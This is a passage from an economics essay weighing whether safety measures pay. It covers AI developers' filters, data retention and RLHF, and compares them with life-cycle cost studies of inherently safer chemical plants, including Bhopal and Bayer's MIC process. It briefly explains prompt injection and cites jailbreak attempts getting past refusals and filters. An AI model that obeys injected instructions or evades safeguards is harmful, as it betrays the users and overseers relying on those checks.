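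Whether this counts as a negative tax depends on what the company would otherwise have done. If it would have withheld the model until the filter improved, the crude filter earned it all the revenue from Fable during those weeks, which could easily outweigh the lost biology business. If it would have released the model without a filter, the filter only lost it customers. Anthropic says its alternative was to withhold the model, and that is the alternative for any company that takes the risk of a biological weapon seriously or expects the government to. A competitor willing to release the model unrestricted would gain nothing from the filter unless the law required it.

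### What customers ask for

Developers that sell safety as a feature have a commercial interest in saying that customers want it. AE Studio has a similar interest in saying that alignment pays. Customers' own reasons for choosing a model are better evidence, though the public learns most of them from the company that made the sale.

The customer testimonials that Anthropic chose to publicize are mainly about performance. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. At the investment firm Millennium, Fable 5.1 found the cause of a rare crash that the firm's engineers had been unable to explain for years. Neither example involves blocking dangerous requests. The launch posts also give no figures for customers who left or joined because of a restriction, and those figures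 would be much more informative than praise.

The complaints a company reports about its own product may be more reliable than the praise, because it has little reason to invent them. Anthropic says that customers raised concerns about Fable 5's price, data storage and safeguards. In September it responded by lowering the cost of typical work by an estimated 25% and making the filters less intrusive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the pattern for new releases, with companies having to address customers' concerns as well as offer a more intelligent model.

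The complaint about data concerned another safety measure. In June Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic on its most powerful models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. For a bank or a hospital, having a supplier hold its confidential data can be a serious drawback, one that tests of a model's abilities don't measure. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Until that system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the models with no data storage. The redesign may satisfy both sides, but for several months the company either imposed the drawback on its customers or went without some of the protection.

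Some safety features appear in the launch posts as reasons to buy. Anthropic advertises Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while it works. It also reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to ignore explicit constraints. Both are controllability measures, and they are obviously useful to a company that lets a model handle its email or code, since that company would be harmed if they failed. Anthropic presents its biology filter differently, acknowledging users' frustration and promising to block less. This evidence comes from only one company's marketing, but its marketing department probably knows what customers will pay for.

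### What the adoption of RLHF shows

Every leading developer uses RLHF, and AE Studio treats this as strong evidence that safety can pay for itself. But RLHF can teach a model to follow instructions and write in a style that people like, as well as to refuse harmful requests. Its adoption therefore shows only that these benefits together are worth more than the training costs.

In the earlier invented example, a raw model is worth 100, a helpful-only model 180, and a helpful and harmless model 172. A company that compares the helpful and harmless model with the raw model will adopt RLHF. It would do the same if learning to refuse had reduced the value to 120 or raised it to 190, so we can't infer from its decision whether the refusals added value.

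Developers could leave out the refusals and keep the rest, but they mostly don't, which is somewhat better evidence. They evidently have some reason to train models to refuse, which could be profit but could also be the law, fear of a scandal, or a sincere wish not to help anyone make a weapon.

Filters are more informative because a developer can adjust them without changing anything else. Anthropic tightened Fable's filters after the suspension, but has otherwise narrowed them whenever it thought it safely could, and it offers a less restricted version to vetted customers. It charges the same for Fable and Mythos, so the price doesn't show how much customers would pay to avoid the restrictions. But biologists and security companies have to apply for the less restricted version, while no developer runs a similar program for models that are worse at following instructions.

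The safety part of RLHF may also provide less protection than its wide adoption suggests. Sharma and colleagues tested their filters on jailbreak attempts that had worked on a helpful-only model. Claude's ordinary training, which included training to be harmless, stopped 14% of them. Adding the filters raised this to over 95%, but required extra computation and led to more refused requests.

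## Life-cycle cost studies of safer chemical plants

Anthropic has to keep paying for its filters because the ability they restrict stays in the model. Chemical companies similarly have to keep paying for alarms, relief valves and sprinklers. Since the 1970s, some engineers have argued that companies could avoid much of this cost by building plants that need less protection.

In a 1977 lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak", Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries, asked why chemical plants had to store so much flammable and toxic material and run at such high temperatures and pressures. Three years earlier, an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people. According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), his lecture was the first full statement of inherent safety,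 the principle that engineers should try to remove a hazard before they settle for controlling it.

Designers can make a chemical plant safer in four ways. They can substitute a safer material, such as water for a flammable solvent, minimize the amount of hazardous material in the plant, moderate the conditions by diluting or cooling the material, or simplify the plant so that people make fewer mistakes. Add-on safeguards, such as walls around tanks, sprinklers and trained operators, can all fail, but a smaller tank limits the worst possible spill even if everything else goes wrong.

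Kletz called one of his books *Cheaper, Safer Plants*, and there are simple reasons to expect safer plants to be cheaper. Edwards (2004), in *Are We Too Risk-Averse for Inherent Safety*, points out that smaller vessels cost less, simpler plants contain less equipment, and a company that avoids a hazard doesn't have to buy, test and maintain equipment to control it. People in the industry told him that safety, health and environmental equipment makes up 10–50% of the cost of building a conventional plant. Companies tend to overlook the possible saving because they regard this equipment as standard.

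### Adding up twenty years of costs

A plant that costs more to build can still be the cheaper one if it costs less to run. To compare two designs, a company can calculate the life-cycle cost of each, which converts every future expense into its value today:

life-cycle cost = K + Σ (O + M + I + pA) / (1 + r)^t + D / (1 + r)^T

- K is the cost of construction.
- O, M and I are the yearly costs of operation, upkeep of safeguards, and insurance.
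- p is the yearly chance of an accident, and A is the loss it would cause beyond what insurance pays.
- D is the cost of closing the plant in its last year, T.
- r is the discount rate, and the sum runs over every year t from 1 to T.

At a discount rate of 5%, a $1 million bill due in 20 years counts as $380,000, because a company that invested that much today at 5% would have $1 million by then.

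The table compares two invented plants that make the same product for 20 years. The conventional plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $60 million. The safer plant has the same chance of an accident but holds less hazardous material, so an accident costs $10 million. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Cost | Conventional plant | Safer plant | Conventional, value today | Safer, value today |
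|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 100 | 115 | 100.0 | 115.0 |
| Operation | 10 a year | 10 a year | 124.6 | 124.6 |
| Upkeep of safeguards | 2 a year | 1.2 a year | 24.9 | 15.0 |
| Insurance | 0.8 a year | 0.6 a year | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Expected accident losses | 0.6 a year | 0.1 a year | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| Closure | 10 | 6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Total | | | 270.8 | 265.6 |

The safer plant costs $15 million more to build but $5.2 million less over its life. At a higher discount rate of 10%, the later savings are worth only $13.4 million today, so the safer plant costs $1.6 million more overall. The two designs cost the same at a rate of about 8.5%. Edwards noted in 2004 that low interest rates favored inherently safer plants for this reason.

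The result also reverses if the company ignores accidents or if other people bear all the losses. The safer plant then costs about $1 million more at the original 5% rate. The safer plant pays for itself only if the yearly chance of an accident is at least 1 in 600. Few companies run enough similar plants for long enough to know whether their own risk is that high.

Many companies don't calculate life-cycle costs. They look at the payback time, which is the number of years a project's savings take to cover its cost. Edwards found that they often wanted their money back within a year. The safer plant saves $1.5 million a year, so its payback time is ten years.

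The comparison changes again if the conventional plant already exists, because the company has spent the $100 million and can't get it back by choosing another design. It would have to pay the full $115 million for a new plant to save about $20 million, and even a partial conversion for $25 million would lose money.

### Six ways to make one chemical

*Quantifying Inherent Safety of Chemical Process Routes* (Lawrence, 1996) tested the claim that the safest plants are also the cheapest. Lawrence used a danger score he had developed with Edwards at Loughborough University to compare six ways of making methyl methacrylate, an ingredient of acrylic plastics.

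Each reaction in a process gets points for its most hazardous chemical, depending on how toxic, flammable and explosive the chemical is and how much of it the reactor holds. It gets further points for high temperature, high pressure and low yield. One process begins by making hydrogen cyanide at 1,200°C, which earns 13 points for the chemical and 15 for the conditions. A process's score is the total for all its reactions. A panel of eight experts, including Kletz, ranked the six processes in much the same order as their scores.

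The costs are for plants in Western Europe in 1988, each making 50,000 tonnes a year. Some figures come from operating plants and others from design studies. The last column adds a 20% yearly return on the money invested in the plant.

| Starting material | Reactions | Danger score | Plant cost (million marks) | Production cost (marks per tonne) | Production cost plus return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
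| Acetone cyanohydrin | 6 | 103 | 244.7 | 1,433 | 2,412 |
| Ethylene, via propionaldehyde | 4 | 79 | 176.4 | 1,332 | 2,038 |
| Propylene | 4 | 67 | 184.7 | 1,026 | 1,765 |
| Ethylene, via methyl propionate | 3 | 52 | 112.8 | 1,074 | 1,525 |
| Isobutylene | 3 | 49 | 168.7 | 1,078 | 1,753 |
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 3 | 47 | 178.1 | 927 | 1,640 |

The danger score accounted for 90% of the variation in the last column and 82% of the variation in production cost, so the safer processes tended to be cheaper. But the safest process was not the cheapest once the plant had to earn a return. With only six processes, the result also depends heavily on the most dangerous one, acetone cyanohydrin. Without it, the 90% falls to about 69%, just below the 70% that Lawrence regarded as a good correlation.

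The number of reactions explains much of the pattern. Every extra reaction adds to the danger score and usually requires more equipment. The study is therefore good evidence that simpler processes cost less, which is part of Kletz's argument, but weaker evidence that removing a particular hazard saves money. Lawrence's figures also left out accident losses and set insurance and property tax at a flat 1% of the plant's cost, whatever its hazards. With realistic figures for accident losses and insurance, the safer processes would probably have looked even cheaper.

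### Savings in working plants

Eight years later, Edwards still had no plant data to confirm that inherently safer plants cost less. He knew of no company that had published figures for the money or time it had saved, which he blamed on commercial secrecy. The figures he had came from people with an interest in the answer. A specialist supplier claimed that its continuous reactor made three times as much product as a conventional stirred tank that held 65,000 times as much material. The supplier's whole plant supposedly cost less than half as much as the tank.

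Companies may also overlook savings. When they choose a process, they usually estimate its cost from the costs of earlier plants, which included a normal amount of protective equipment. The estimate for an inherently safer plant therefore includes equipment the plant won't need. By the time engineers could correct the estimate from a detailed design, the company has usually chosen a process.

Edwards and a colleague surveyed 63 safety specialists in 11 countries and collected 39 reasons for not using inherently safer design. Of these, 25 amounted to doubts about the benefits, including cost, or a preference for traditional methods. After a fire and a chlorine leak, one manufacturer could have started making chlorine as needed, but it rebuilt its large storage tank because that was the quickest way to resume production and keep its customers.

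*The Feasibility of Encouraging Inherently Safer Production in Industrial Firms* (Zwetsloot and Ashford, 2002) describes two projects in the Netherlands and two in Greece, carried out in 1997 and 1998. Three were in existing plants and one was on a new design. The project teams examined each process for hazards, searched for safer alternatives with the company's staff, and estimated what the changes would cost and save. Most of the options had payback times of under two years, and the companies carried out about a quarter of them during the project.

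These results probably make inherent safety look more profitable than it usually is. Zwetsloot and Ashford had trouble persuading companies to take part, so those that agreed may have expected to benefit. Also, many of the options were traditional safeguards or repairs. At a Dutch steel company's acid plant, the one option without a short payback time was replacing the chemical process, which would have done the most to remove the hazard.

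The acid plant became safer anyway. It had 14 environmental incidents in 1997, but 13 of them happened before its staff joined the project. Most of the improvement came before the company had made any of the proposed changes, apparently because operators, engineers and maintenance workers had worked out together why the process kept going wrong.

A food company in Greece was planning a plant that would refine edible oil with a flammable solvent. The researchers suggested distilling the oil under high vacuum instead, a widely used method that needs no solvent, and calculated that it made economic sense. The company rejected the idea on financial grounds. Zwetsloot and Ashford suspected that the real reason was reluctance, since the people responsible for the plant had opposed the researchers' project from the start. Those people had also withheld information from the researchers, so the researchers'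 estimate may have missed costs that the company knew about.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *The Business Case for Process Safety* (2018) makes broader claims. The center is part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The member companies it surveyed reported that spending on safety reduced downtime and maintenance costs and raised productivity. The center also found that share prices fell relative to the market after all 12 major accidents it reviewed. It puts the average property damage from a major accident at $330 million and says lost business typically costs another two to three times as much.

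The $330 million comes from a list of the 100 largest losses between 1974 and 2015, so it describes the worst accidents, not typical ones. It is an estimate of A in the life-cycle formula, but the center gives no figure for p, the chance of such an accident, or for what its members spend to prevent one. The evidence also concerns safety management in general, including maintenance, training and strict procedures, much of which controls hazards without removing them from the plant.

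Engineers still tend to publish successes. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023) describes several "success stories", including one about a plant that changed the fittings on its relief valves so that nobody could install them backward. Changes like this are cheap and sensible, but the article doesn't report how much any of them saved. It also suggests that stainless steel pipes may cost less over their life than ordinary steel ones, which need painting to prevent corrosion. That is plausible, but checking it would require the prices of the pipes and the painting.

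### A safer process that the owner turned down

A pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, shows why a company may reject a safer process. The plant made and stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 and killed more than 3,000 people almost immediately. In 2008 an explosion in another part of the Institute plant killed two workers and threw debris against the shield around an MIC tank. Congress then requested the National Research Council's report.

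Edwards uses Bhopal as the worst example of an unnecessary hazard. The plant there made carbaryl, a pesticide, and could have combined the same raw materials in a different order without producing MIC, the deadly intermediate. But the Institute plant had made carbaryl without MIC from 1961 to 1977 and then switched to it. The older process was highly corrosive, produced a lot of waste and converted only 86% of its main ingredient into carbaryl, compared with 92% for the new one. The MIC-free process was apparently more expensive. The National Research Council thought the switch to MIC might even have reduced the total risk, if the pollution from the old process did enough harm.

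By 2010 the plant belonged to the German company Bayer, which compared its method of making MIC with four others. A method developed by DuPont had a low operating cost, like Bayer's own, and could make MIC as the next stage of production needed it, so the plant would have to store very little. The other three cost more to run. All four would have required new equipment, more research, and new Environmental Protection Agency approval for the pesticides. Waiting for approval might have kept the products off the market for a growing season or longer, and farmers who switched to other products might never have returned.

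Bayer also worried about quality. Its own process made MIC that was 99.9% pure, and aldicarb, another of its pesticides, needed that purity. Impurities could make the finished granules clump or give off toxic dust, so a process that was safer for the plant's neighbors might have been more dangerous for people using the pesticide.

DuPont had much less to lose when it adopted its method at a plant in La Porte, Texas. It had been buying MIC from Institute until restrictions imposed after Bhopal on transporting the chemical forced it to make its own. It installed a process that kept only a few pounds of MIC in the system at a time, and its neighbors accepted the plan. Such a process was practical for a company that needed new equipment anyway but unattractive to one with a working plant.

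Bayer kept its process and announced a $25 million project to improve it. The project cut the maximum stock of MIC from 200,000 pounds to 40,000 and added further protection. In February 2011, local residents sued and a court halted the planned restart of production. Bayer abandoned MIC production the next month because it could no longer be ready for that year's growing season. It had already planned to stop making MIC in 2012, so the $25 million would have had little time to pay off even without the lawsuit.

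The committee was instructed to estimate the costs and benefits of the alternatives, including National Research Council benefit categories such as lower liability and cheaper emergency preparation. It could not produce a full account. A complete analysis of one alternative typically costs millions of dollars, according to the National Academies, and no process was best in every respect. The committee could therefore explain Bayer's choice but not determine which process had the lowest life-cycle cost.

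### Accidents that cost somebody else

The National Research Council gives an example of how a company should value accident prevention. If an accident would cost the company $50 million and has a 3% chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $1.5 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth buying if it costs less than $750,000 a year. The same calculation can justify leaving a safeguard out, which may be why Bridges and Mohandas (2026), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, call the technique a "double-edged sword".

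If the accident would also do $200 million of damage to the surrounding town, the safeguard is worth another $3 million a year to the people who live there. The company will leave this benefit out of its calculation unless somebody makes it pay for the damage. Workers who know about the danger can demand higher wages, but neighbors have to rely on lawsuits, regulators and protests to shift some of the cost to the company.

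Companies may also underestimate the chance of an accident. If three safeguards each fail once in 10,000 times, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a trillion times. At Bhopal the failures were not independent. One badly run maintenance department can disable several safeguards at once. Calculations often ignore such shared causes, which makes add-on safeguards look better than they are and removing the hazard look less worthwhile.

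Removing a hazard from one place can also move the risk elsewhere. A water-treatment plant that replaces chlorine with bleach protects its own neighbors, but the bleach factory may then need more chlorine. A smaller storage tank may need many truck deliveries instead of a few by rail. A company that counts only its own plant's costs will record a saving in both cases.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

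None of these engineers was writing about AI. Edwards compares inherent safety with green chemistry, and Zwetsloot and Ashford compare it with pollution prevention. Applying their findings to AI models is an analogy, and it fits some terms of the earlier payback test much better than others.

The chemical-plant analogy fits S, the saving on other safeguards, fairly well. A model without a dangerous ability may need less filtering, just as a plant without a toxic gas doesn't need alarms for it. But there is less to save, because safety-related equipment may account for 10–50% of the cost of building a conventional plant, while Anthropic's latest filters add only about 1% to the computing bill. A developer that still has to filter for other subjects would save only part of that 1%.

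The saving also has less time to build up than it does in a chemical plant. Suppose that removing a subject from a model's training data costs a developer $8 million in expert labels and data filtering, and makes a $5 million-a-year filter unnecessary. If the model stayed in use for 20 years, as a chemical plant does, avoiding the filter would save about $62 million in today's money at a 5% discount rate. If the developer replaces the model after a year, the saving is less than $5 million, and it can cover the $8 million only if later models can use the same filtered text.

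Frequent replacement also gives AI developers an advantage. The Institute plant made MIC in much the same way for more than 40 years because changing the process would have meant rebuilding around it. AI developers train new models far more often, and each pretraining run is like building a new plant, so they can leave something out from the start. Unlearning is closer to a retrofit, and in the removal experiments it often damaged abilities the developer wanted to keep. C, the cost of building and running the measure, is therefore lower for a developer that plans ahead.

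The analogy is weakest for U, the value of the uses that customers lose. A company that redesigns a chemical plant can usually sell the same product, and most customers don't know or care how it is made. Aldicarb was an exception because changing the process might have changed the granules. Removing virology knowledge from a model affects a vaccine researcher far more directly, because the researcher is paying for that knowledge. The removal is more like giving up a pesticide than finding a safer way to make it. The National Research Council also mentions the option of giving up the pesticide, and notes that this could lead to lost crops and higher food prices.

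L, the losses that a measure prevents, is hard to estimate in both industries. Large chemical accidents are so rare that engineers have to calculate their likelihood from models of how safeguards fail, but they can draw on decades of accidents and a list of what the largest ones cost. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophic misuse, and the suspension of Fable 5 is only one case. Assuming that safeguards fail independently is also riskier for AI, because an attacker can keep searching for a prompt that gets past both the model's refusals and its filters.

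R, the extra revenue from customers who trust the product, depends on different people in the two industries. Chemical companies need the trust of their neighbors and regulators, who can stop a plant from operating, as Bayer learned. AI companies also need regulators' trust, but their customers use the model directly and notice when it refuses a request or can't answer a question.

Much of the best evidence that safety pays in chemical plants comes from better control of a process, which is more like making an AI model controllable than removing one of its abilities. Staff at the Dutch acid plant reduced incidents by understanding their equipment better, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety's members credit careful maintenance and design for their higher output. A plant that does what its operators intend has fewer accidents and makes more product, much as a model that follows instructions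 is both safer and more useful. Replacing the acid plant's chemical process would have removed more of the hazard, but it was the only change not expected to pay for itself quickly.
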